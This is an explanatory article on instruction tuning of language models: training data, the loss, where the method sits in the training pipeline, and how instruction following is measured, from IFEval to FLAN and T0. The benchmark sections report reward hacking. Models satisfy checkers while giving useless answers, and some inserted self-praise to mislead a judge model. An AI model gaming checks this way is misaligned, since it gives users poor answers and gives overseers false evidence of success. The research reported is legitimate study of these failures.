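# Instruction tuning of language models: does it still work, and where does it fail to generalise?

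## What instruction tuning is and how it is done

Instruction tuning trains a language model to carry out requests. Developers start with a model that already predicts text, collect instructions paired with good responses, and train the model to produce those responses. The method spread in 2021 and 2022 through projects such as FLAN, which rewrote existing language datasets as instructions, and OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Researchers often call it supervised fine-tuning (SFT), though SFT strictly covers any training in which a model imitates example outputs, and instruction tuning is its best-known use.

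Instruction tuning starts with a base model, which has not been trained as an assistant. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software builds a continuation by picking one token after another. Nothing in this procedure marks a question as something to answer. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because the text looks like the start of a list.

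The same textbook gives an example with real model output. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly continued with George W. Bush, but then kept generating text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

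The base model evidently had the fact, and later training changed what the model wrote after it. Instruction tuning may not account for all of that change, because Tülu 3 also went through other kinds of training. A small exercise that accompanies the textbook shows the effect of instruction tuning more clearly, because it applies instruction tuning alone to a base model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops where it should.

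### Collecting the examples

People are the oldest source of examples. InstructGPT's developers used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by humans, and a human-written set of about that size was still among the best available soon after ChatGPT came out. Writing good responses is slow, so developers also convert existing datasets. For instance, they can turn a collection of film reviews with ratings into a set of instructions by using a template to add "Is this review positive or negative?" to each review.

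The third source of examples is another language model, and it is now the main one. Tülu 3's roughly one million examples came mainly from stronger models. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes two released versions of a small open model, one tuned on human data and the other on templated data plus instructions from ChatGPT. The AI company Reflection used an earlier version of its own model to write the examples for its Beam model and filtered them for correctness, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

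Instruction-tuning datasets vary enormously in size. LIMA, a well-known hand-picked set, has 1,000 examples, while the final mix in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, has 9.01 million. Lambert's rule of thumb is that around a million prompts are enough for an excellent result and that returns diminish quickly after that.

### Putting the examples into a chat template

A model processes a single sequence of tokens, so a conversation needs a fixed layout, called the chat template. The template labels each message with a role: "system" for background instructions from the developer, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. Special markers show where each message begins and ends. When someone uses the finished model, the software applies the same template to the conversation and adds the marker that opens an assistant message. The model then generates text until it produces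 the marker that closes the message.

That closing marker is part of the training data too, which is how the model learns to stop.

### The loss

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the example responses more probable. The quantity it reduces, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct response token. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the usual version as a mean over all response tokens:

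$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i |R_i|}\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|} \log p_\theta\left(r_{i,j} \mid P_i, r_{i,1}, \ldots, r_{i,j-1}\right)$$

Here $P_i$ is the prompt in example $i$, $R_i$ is its response, $r_{i,j}$ is token $j$ of that response, and $p_\theta$ is the probability under a model with parameters $\theta$. The prompt appears only as context, to the right of the bar, so its tokens add nothing to the loss. Practitioners call this prompt masking. Otherwise the loss is the same as in pretraining.

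Suppose the example response to the question about France has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and the closing marker. The model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the total loss is about 2.30 and the mean is 0.77. The full stop contributes most because it has the lowest probability. If training raised that probability to 0.5, the total would fall to about 1.61.

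Some papers, such as *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), sum the token losses within each response and average over examples, instead of averaging over all tokens. Across a whole dataset, the two losses differ only by a constant factor, so in both a 500-token response has a hundred times the weight of a five-token one.

In longer conversations, developers must also decide which assistant messages count towards the loss. Some train on all of them and others only on the last. Newer training data adds private reasoning and calls to outside tools. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a loss that covers both the model's reasoning and its final answer. The *Rufus-Air* recipe excludes system messages, user messages and tool outputs from the loss. Only 23.5 million of its 66.7 million conversational turns count towards the loss.

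### Should the prompt count?

Chatterjee and colleagues tested the convention of masking the prompt. They gave prompt tokens and response tokens separate weights, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.2. They tuned five base models, with one to eight billion parameters, on three datasets, for a total of 525 training runs. They evaluated the results on five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, conversation and instruction following.

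The usual loss weights, 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response, did not give the best average score in any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. A weight of 1 on both gave the best average in one pairing. On individual benchmarks, some weight on the prompt was best in 43 of 75 cases. The best weights gave an average relative improvement of 6.55% over the usual loss.

That average probably overstates what a developer would gain. The researchers chose the best weights using the same benchmarks they reported, and the best of 35 settings will tend to beat any one fixed setting partly by luck. The gains were also uneven. Six pairings gained more than 10%, and most of the others gained less than 3%. For Mistral-7B on the largest dataset, the best prompt weight was zero. With no prompt term, lowering the response weight only multiplies the whole loss by a constant, so the one-point gain there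 can't have come from learning on prompts.

Still, independent evidence supports the basic idea. In *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, Shi (2025) gave instructions full weight and compared this with ordinary instruction tuning on seven datasets. The change helped most when instructions were long and outputs short, or when there were few examples. The model also had a higher loss on its training responses and a lower loss on new ones, which is consistent with less overfitting.

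The two studies disagree about when to put weight on the prompt. Chatterjee and colleagues found that higher prompt weights suited data whose responses were long relative to the prompts, although that pattern rests on only three datasets. Giving the prompt some weight can improve generalisation, but nobody has a dependable rule for choosing how much.

In these runs, training on the prompts alone, with no weight on responses, surprisingly still improved the base models on four of the five benchmarks when the dataset was large and varied.

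### Where the method sits in today's training sequence

A current model typically goes through pretraining, mid-training, instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, in roughly that order. Developers call the stages from instruction tuning onwards "post-training".

Pretraining supplies most of the training text, which amounted to 23.8 trillion tokens for Beam. Mid-training then uses a smaller, more selective mixture, often heavy in mathematics, code and questions with answers. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) acknowledges. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, by Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), also includes changes to the training schedule and increases in the length of text a model can handle. Meta's 30-billion-parameter model for personal computers had two mid-training phases, according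 to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). The first added synthetic reasoning, and the second added examples of tool use and longer texts.

Instruction tuning comes next, and in some recipes it is now a short preparation for reinforcement learning. Reflection used a brief instruction-tuning phase to establish the response format, the syntax for calling tools and some reasoning behaviour, then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 chips. *Rufus-Air* argues that a model should already have stable formats and broad coverage before reinforcement learning, so that later rewards refine its behaviour instead of teaching it from scratch.

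Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other, and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model directly on these pairs. The older method first trains a separate reward model to score responses by predicted human preference, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score higher.

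In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts at a task instead of learning from example responses. A program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. RLVR suits mathematics and code, where a program can confirm that an answer is right.

Recipes differ, and new steps keep appearing. Muse Glimmer and the model in Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) both went through on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained writes a response and a stronger or more specialised model supplies target probabilities for the next token at each position.

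### Why a released model is poor evidence about instruction tuning

Developers usually release an assistant version of a base model, which they call an instruct model. Comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because the instruct model has usually been through other training stages as well.

Olmo 3, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how inaccurate the comparison can be. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that its instruct model went through SFT on reasoning, SFT on instructions, DPO and RLVR. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version scored 8.2% on a competition mathematics test after SFT, 23.3% after DPO and 57.9% at the end of training.

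The base model can also complicate the comparison, because it may already have been trained on instructions. Olmo 3's mid-training data included instruction-tuning examples, and instructions can be introduced even earlier. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a system that turns ordinary documents into instruction-answer pairs for pretraining. One of the resulting datasets has about 300 billion tokens, nearly seven times as many as the whole SFT mix in *Rufus-Air*. A model pretrained on such data is still a base model by the usual definition.

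Researchers can reliably avoid this problem by tuning a base model themselves and applying no other stage, as Chatterjee and colleagues did in their main comparison. Or they can use models whose developers released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after every stage. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used two such models to study how well language models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Post-training changed those judgements, and comparing the checkpoints showed that the change happened at the SFT stage.

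### What "model generation" means

A model generation is the set of base models from one period or release. Successive generations differ in data and training methods as well as size (the number of parameters). Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, both used in the prompt-weighting study, belong to the same generation but differ in size.

The distinction matters because the amount of training text has changed. An influential 2022 estimate put the most efficient use of computing power at about 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), recent production models use hundreds or thousands because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Methods have changed too. For the first 95% of its pretraining, Muse Glimmer learned to match the probabilities of a larger Meta model instead of simply predicting the next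 token.

Two base models of equal size, one from 2022 and one from 2026, may differ greatly in what they learned before instruction tuning. Comparing small and large models from one family therefore can't show whether the method still helps new generations. An instruct model's release date also doesn't show which generation its base model belongs to. For example, the Allen Institute raised OLMoE Instruct's average benchmark score from 35 to 48 in its second version through new post-training, with most of the pretraining unchanged.

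### Three views of what the training does

A central dispute is still whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives a model new abilities or mainly teaches it to imitate the form of its examples, according to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). The general-skill view is that instruction tuning teaches a model to follow instructions, including for tasks that were not among its examples. The elicitation view is that the model gained its abilities in pretraining and that instruction tuning mainly brings them out in usable form. The memorisation view is that imitating examples fits a model narrowly to its training data, and that reinforcement learning generalises better.

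## How instruction following is measured

Researchers measure instruction following in four main ways. They can test a model on held-out tasks, which are tasks with known answers that developers kept out of its training. They can use a program to check whether a response meets stated requirements, or have a judge model, a language model that scores other models' responses, work through a checklist. They can also run a preference test, in which a person or a judge model picks the better of two responses.

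Different tests can rank the same models differently. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that WizardLM-13B beat GPT-3.5 by 89.2% to 86.3% on AlpacaEval, a preference test. But when it added constraints (requirements on the response, such as a word limit) to simple requests one at a time, GPT-3.5 followed an average of 2.9 before failing, compared with 2.2 for WizardLM-13B.

### IFEval: checking constraints with a program

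The best-known test that uses a program to check responses is IFEval, which a Google team introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints from 25 types. A prompt might ask for at least 400 words, only lowercase letters, no commas, or a particular closing phrase. The prompts contain 834 constraints, according to *Online Dynamic Batching with Formal Guarantees for LLM Training* (2026), or about 1.5 each.

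To write the prompts, the team attached randomly chosen constraints to basic requests such as "write an essay". Some combinations made no sense, like five paragraphs in under 20 words, so the team used a language model to find and remove them. The model also reworded the remaining prompts, since otherwise a good score might only reflect familiarity with one phrasing. People then checked and edited every prompt.

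Strict scoring runs the checking program on the response exactly as the model wrote it, which sometimes fails a response that a person would accept. For example, if the prompt asks for the ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts those words in bold, the formatting symbols break the match. Loose scoring therefore checks the original response and seven altered versions, made by removing the formatting symbols, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The response passes if any version does. This can pass responses that didn't follow the instruction, because deleting a line may bring an overlong response under its word limit, so Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one.

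There are also two ways to count successes. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met (the paper calls each constraint an "instruction"). Suppose four prompts have 1, 2, 2 and 3 constraints, and a model meets 1, 2, 1 and 2 of them. It meets every constraint in two of the four prompts, which gives a prompt-level accuracy of 50%, and six of the eight constraints overall, which gives an instruction-level accuracy of 75%.

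An "IFEval score" can therefore mean several things. In the original paper, GPT-4 scored 76.9% by prompt under strict scoring and 85.4% by instruction under loose scoring. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four scores, which would give GPT-4 81.3%. Readers comparing two papers could easily mistake a difference in scoring for a difference between models.

Prompt-level scores also depend heavily on how many constraints each prompt has. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each constraint would fully satisfy 90% of prompts with one constraint but only 73% of prompts with three.

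### Sampling error

Even with identical scoring, small differences may be noise. A test's prompts are a sample of all the prompts its makers could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ prompts, the usual 95% margin is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% from one run on IFEval's 541 prompts has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way. On the newer IFBench, which has 300 prompts, the same score has a margin of about 4.5 points. The difference between two models' IFEval scores has a larger margin, about 4.8 points if both score near 80% and their errors are independent. Comparing the models prompt by prompt usually narrows this margin, because models tend to fail on the same prompts.

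Language models also give different responses to the same prompt when their tokens are sampled at random. Some developers reduce this noise by averaging over several attempts. *No Second Run* (2026), for instance, uses four responses per prompt on both IFEval and IFBench. But treating four responses to each of 541 prompts as if they came from 2,164 independent prompts makes the margin of error look too small. Correct standard errors, which group the responses to each prompt, can be more than three times the naive ones, according to *evalci* (2026). The same problem affects instruction-level scores, because constraints in one prompt share a response.

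The methods for calculating error bars are old, but model developers have been slow to use them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that error bars were still mostly missing from question-and-answer tests. These error bars only account for variation in the choice of prompts and responses. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method works should also repeat the training, since two runs of the same recipe can produce different models.

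### How saturated is IFEval?

The highest reported scores on IFEval are close to the maximum. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) collected scores that developers reported up to March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 both scored 94.0%, and MiniMax M2.5 scored 87.5%. At 94%, the margin of error from sampling is about two points, a third of the six points that remain below a perfect score.

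Real progress can fail to show up on a saturated test. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve how Meta's Llama 4 Maverick follows complicated instructions. The model's score on their own, harder test rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, while its IFEval score went from 89.9% to 90.0%.

High scores may also come from practice on IFEval's particular constraints. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) built preference-training data from 433 IFEval prompts and tested on the other 108. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score much more on those 108 prompts (from 71.2% to 90.7%) than on FollowBench (from 50.9% to 55.4%) or IFBench (from 26.5% to 32.0%), which uses different constraints from IFEval.

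Developers have responded by reporting several tests together. *Rufus-Air*, for example, reports results on IFEval, IFBench, MultiChallenge (which tests longer conversations) and Arena-Hard (a preference test).

### Meeting the constraints without doing the task

IFEval doesn't check whether an answer is correct, which is a deeper problem than saturation. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires fewer than 487 words. The program only counts the words, so a short response that named the wrong person, or nobody, would pass.

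A model can satisfy a constraint without usefully answering the request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave models IFBench requests with and without their constraints, and had three strong judge models rate how well each response answered the request on a scale from 1 to 10. For one request without its constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a substantive explanation and scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and scored 2.00, although the checking program gave this reply full credit. An explanation containing five numbers would also have passed, so the constraint didn't force the model to give a useless answer.

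Among current frontier models, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. All the models compared in this way answered well without constraints, so lack of ability alone doesn't explain the weak answers.

Yoon and colleagues explain the gap with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and a response $y$:

$$p(y \mid x,c) \propto p(c \mid y,x)\, p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that the response meets the constraints. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone, which roughly indicates whether the response answers the question. A checking program measures only the first factor.

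The omission becomes more serious when developers use the same program as a reward in training. In five model set-ups, reinforcement learning with this reward raised average constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 27.0% to 44.9%, but average answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. The researchers then tried a reward that also depended on how likely the response was given the request alone. It added a bonus when this likelihood was within the original model's normal range and gave nothing when it was unusually high, which discouraged repetitive text. Constraint satisfaction rose less, to 34.6%, but quality held at 4.59.

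The quality scores come from judge models and so contain errors of their own. Still, a large rise in a constraint score doesn't guarantee that a model has become better at doing what people ask.

### Checklists

Checklists can cover requirements that a simple program can't check, including whether the model did the task at all. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its questions include whether there are ten reviews from ten customers, whether each is one sentence long, and whether the summary captures the main points. The final score is the share of questions answered "yes".

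People agree more when they judge a response point by point than when they give it one overall score. Three experts assessed responses to 50 instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with the checklist. The researchers used each method to work out which of two models had done better on an instruction. Agreement between the experts, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.28 with overall scores and 0.53 with checklists.

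FollowBench is more useful for finding out how many constraints a model can follow at once. Its 820 instructions are arranged in series that add constraints one at a time, up to five. For example, a request for five films becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990. Programs check the responses to closed questions, and a judge model checks the responses to open-ended ones. The test reports the share of constraints met and the share of responses that meet all of them. With one constraint, the late 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 84.7% on both measures. With five, it met 72.3% of the constraints, and 61.9% of its responses met them all.

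AdvancedIF is closer to how people use assistants. Experts wrote its 1,645 prompts and a checklist for each. Some prompts contain six or more instructions, some depend on earlier parts of a conversation, and others test whether the model follows the developer's system message. A response passes only if it meets every item on its checklist. GPT-5 had the highest average in the original tests, 77.9%. The experts kept only prompts on which a model had already failed, so this score doesn't estimate how often GPT-5 follows ordinary requests.

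### How reliable are judge models?

Checklist scores depend on the judge's accuracy, and published accuracy figures vary widely. In InFoBench, GPT-4 matched the experts' answers on 89% of checklist questions, compared with 84% for crowd workers. GPT-4 cost about $19 for the 50 instructions, compared with an estimated $1,416 for experts. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 between a judge and human experts on single constraints.

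But accurate answers to individual questions can still produce wrong comparisons between models, which are what people care about. When Qin and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to decide which of two models had done better on an instruction, or whether they had tied, the result matched the experts' only 59% of the time. Most errors confused a tie with a win, and GPT-4 reversed the winner in 3% of cases. Averaging over many instructions should remove some of these errors, but not a consistent bias towards one model.

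Judges do much worse on disputed cases. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,486 judgements about whether a response met a single criterion. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the response met and its accuracy on those the response missed, so guessing scores about 50%. GPT-4o, a common choice of judge, scored 84.4% on the easier cases and 56.0% on the hard ones. On the hard cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 scored 72.3%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored highest, at 84.8%.

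Those figures understate how well judges would do on a typical checklist. The researchers began with four judge models, threw out every criterion on which all four agreed immediately, and kept for the hard set only the cases that still divided them after a second look. The score for o3 is biased upwards, however, because o3 was one of two models that settled the correct labels for the hard set and so was partly graded against its own judgements. When people checked 160 labels from the whole collection, they agreed with 85%.

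A judge's accuracy depends on how researchers use it as well as which model they choose. In FollowBench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 88% of 100 cases when its prompt showed how constraints had been added to the instruction one at a time. Agreement was 79% without that history, and 67% when the judge rated only overall quality. The experts agreed with one another 85% of the time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that weaker judges were especially sensitive to prompt wording, and that checking many criteria at once took less effort but was less accurate. Taking a majority vote over several judgements helped, though each extra judgement helped less.

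In AdvancedIF, the judge is o3-mini. Its F1 score against human labels, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.723. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.515 as a judge before He and colleagues trained it for the task, and 0.728 afterwards. Judging errors matter more under all-or-nothing scoring. If a judge were right about each criterion 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all seven criteria on a checklist right about 70% of the time.

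A model can also learn to exploit its judge. In early training runs, He and colleagues saw responses that included self-praise, such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving a higher reward. They added a checklist item that penalised this.

### Preference tests and the advantage of long answers

Preference tests suit requests that have no single right answer and no obvious checklist. MT-Bench, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), has 80 two-part questions. The first part might ask for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the second for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A judge model can compare two responses or give each a score. With GPT-4 as the judge, its choices matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

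Despite that agreement, the model judges had several biases. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers and then swapped their order, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and count inconsistent verdicts as a tie. The researchers also lengthened answers containing a list by adding a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. Judges also seemed to favour their own responses, but there wasn't enough data to confirm this.

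Judging has improved since 2023, but the comparisons have also become harder. A GPT-4o judge picked correctly 56.6% of the time on the hard response pairs in *JudgeBench* (2024). Style can also lead judges to prefer a response that follows the instruction less well, according to earlier work described in *MCJudgeBench* (2026).

Researchers have studied the effect of response length most closely on AlpacaEval. A judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the model's win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself by definition, but *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that its win rate fell to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

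They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$\text{logistic}\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{len}}}{\text{sd}(\Delta_{\text{len}})}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the general quality of the two models. $\Delta_{\text{len}}$ is the difference in length between their responses, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of its effect. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra word matters less once the difference is large. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how the model would have done if its responses had been as long as the baseline's.

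After the correction, the baseline's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous responses, from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models, this improvement fell just short of statistical significance. Open models dropped the most places, which is consistent with their developers having trained them to write the long answers that the uncorrected test rewarded.

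Corrected win rates are still somewhat sensitive to length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length the researchers asked for. The paper argues that many requests don't have a correct length, and that stating one in the prompt removes the ambiguity.

A preference score also combines everything a judge likes, including accuracy, tone, detail and presentation. It can show that instruction tuning made a model more pleasant to use without showing that the model got better at following instructions.

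### Held-out tasks

Accuracy on held-out tasks is the most direct evidence about generalisation, and it usually needs no judge. It is an imperfect measure of instruction following, though, because a model may understand an instruction and still fail for lack of knowledge. On maths tests, the score can also depend on how the grading program parses the answer.

How much the held-out material differs from the training data also matters. New examples from the training dataset test generalisation much less than a new dataset or a new kind of task. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) trained 100 copies of an early language model in almost the same way. The copies scored alike on new examples from the training dataset, but their accuracy ranged from 4% to 76% on one category of a test designed to catch reliance on superficial shortcuts.

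In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether success on one held-out test predicts success on another. They fine-tuned two families of base models, OPT and OLMo 2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each model learned from at most 128 examples from one dataset. They tested it on seven other datasets for the same task at several points during training.

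A plain correlation between those test scores would be misleading, because a model that learns the task better should improve on all of them. The researchers therefore predicted each held-out score from the model's score on the familiar dataset, then checked whether checkpoints that did better than predicted on one held-out test also did better than predicted on the others.

The correlations showed no consistent pattern across models. Two test sets could be strongly positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models weren't more consistent. Raw scores also varied. After training on one dataset, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on a closely related test but 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The largest OLMo 2 model scored 69.6% on the second test but trailed the OPT model by 16 points on a third. In the version published in July 2026,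 Boglioni and colleagues added a third model family, SmolLM, and reached the same conclusion.

The study covers one narrow task and small training sets, not broad instruction tuning, and the researchers couldn't establish whether the base models had seen the test data in pretraining. Its results are also compatible with better models tending to do better overall. But if results are this inconsistent across datasets for a single task, establishing that instruction tuning has taught a general skill requires several tests that differ from the training data in different ways, not just one held-out test.

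## The view that instruction tuning teaches a general ability to follow instructions

If instruction tuning teaches a general skill, a model trained on some kinds of task should also get better at others. Several teams tested this between 2021 and 2023, and their results are still the main evidence for the general-skill view.

### FLAN and its held-out tasks

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started with LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. They wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 existing datasets. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive. They called the model tuned on this data FLAN.

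The team sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). To test FLAN on a cluster, they trained it only on the others, so "FLAN" is a set of models, each trained on a different selection of clusters. When two clusters were similar, they left out both. For example, the model they tested on inference was not trained on recognising paraphrases either.

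FLAN beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples (zero-shot prompting). FLAN still won on ten datasets when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting) and FLAN had none. These counts use whichever FLAN template did best on separate development data. The researchers also checked whether test questions had leaked into LaMDA-PT's pretraining text. Many datasets overlapped with that text, but scores on the questions that hadn't leaked weren't systematically lower.

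The comparison with LaMDA-PT is better evidence about instruction tuning than the comparison with GPT-3, which had different pretraining. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, rose from 41.8% to 77.4%. On the first part of ANLI, a difficult inference test where guessing gives 33.3%, it rose from 39.6% to 47.7%. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, barely changed.

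Translation is a more ambiguous case. LaMDA-PT's score for French to English rose from 7.2 to 35.5 after instruction tuning on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. But the untuned model reached 34.7 when its prompt included five worked examples. It could evidently translate already, and it gained the ability to do so from an instruction alone. A supporter of the elicitation view would also expect this result.

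FLAN beat its base model, LaMDA-PT, on only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and pronoun resolution. In most of these tests, the model has to finish a sentence or paragraph, which a base model already does, so an instruction adds little.

### What the gain depended on

If FLAN learned a general skill, training on more kinds of task should improve it. Wei and colleagues held out three task clusters and trained on between one and seven of the others. The average held-out score rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one also raised the score, by almost 10% on average. Writing more templates for the same dataset made hardly any difference.

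Another possibility is that the improvement comes entirely from training on many tasks, not from the instructions. To test this, the team trained one version on inputs and outputs alone, and another on inputs labelled only with the task and dataset names. The scores below are averages over four held-out clusters.

| Training prompts | Test prompts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 55.2 |
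| Inputs only | Instructions | 37.3 |
| Task and dataset names | Instructions | 46.6 |
| Task and dataset names | Task and dataset names | 47.0 |

The model trained on bare inputs had never seen a prompt like the ones in the test, so its low score isn't surprising. In the last row, the model had seen such prompts, but a name conveys less about an unfamiliar task than a sentence does. In the third row, the model gets the full instruction, but in a format it hasn't practised. These two comparisons have different flaws, but in both, training on real instructions added about eight points.

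The last ablation was the hardest to reconcile with the general-skill view. Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. Tuning made the two largest models, at 68 and 137 billion, better at held-out tasks, but it made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity, leaving none for a general skill.

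### T0 and the small-model problem

That result didn't hold up as a general rule. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained a single 11-billion-parameter model, T0, without four types of task, which they held out for testing. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which was about 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. The researchers reported T0's median score across all their prompts for each dataset rather than the best score. A three-billion-parameter version also improved on held-out tasks.

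The T0 paper offered two explanations for its disagreement with FLAN. The first was the underlying model. T0 was built from Google's T5, an encoder-decoder model, which processes the input with one component and writes the output with another. T5 had also learned to fill in missing text before it learned to continue text, whereas FLAN's LaMDA-PT had only learned to continue it. The second was the prompts, which came from 36 contributors who were encouraged to be creative. One prompt has the user pose as a Quora administrator deciding whether to merge two questions. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets, in contrast to FLAN's result with extra templates.

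The T0 experiments can't show which explanation is right, because both things changed at once. Either way, the threshold somewhere above eight billion parameters was specific to FLAN's set-up. Chatterjee and colleagues tuned much newer text-continuing base models with one to eight billion parameters, and these also improved on most benchmarks, even in some runs that trained only on the prompts.

Although T0 was trained to follow instructions, it did much better without them on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. Its median accuracy was 33.65% with instructions and 57.93% without.

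### Scaling to more than 1,600 tasks

FLAN's instructions averaged about eight words. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors. The task definitions averaged 57 words and usually came with worked examples. They held out 12 categories containing 154 tasks for testing, and removed any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task. That left 757 training tasks in English.

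They trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on these tasks and called it Tk-Instruct. They scored it with ROUGE-L, which measures how much a response overlaps with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. On the 119 held-out English tasks, the untuned T5 scored 30.2, GPT-3 45.0, InstructGPT 52.1 and Tk-Instruct 62.0. A T5 trained directly on examples of the test tasks scored 74.3, so instruction tuning on other tasks closed about 72% of the gap between the untuned T5 and the directly trained one.

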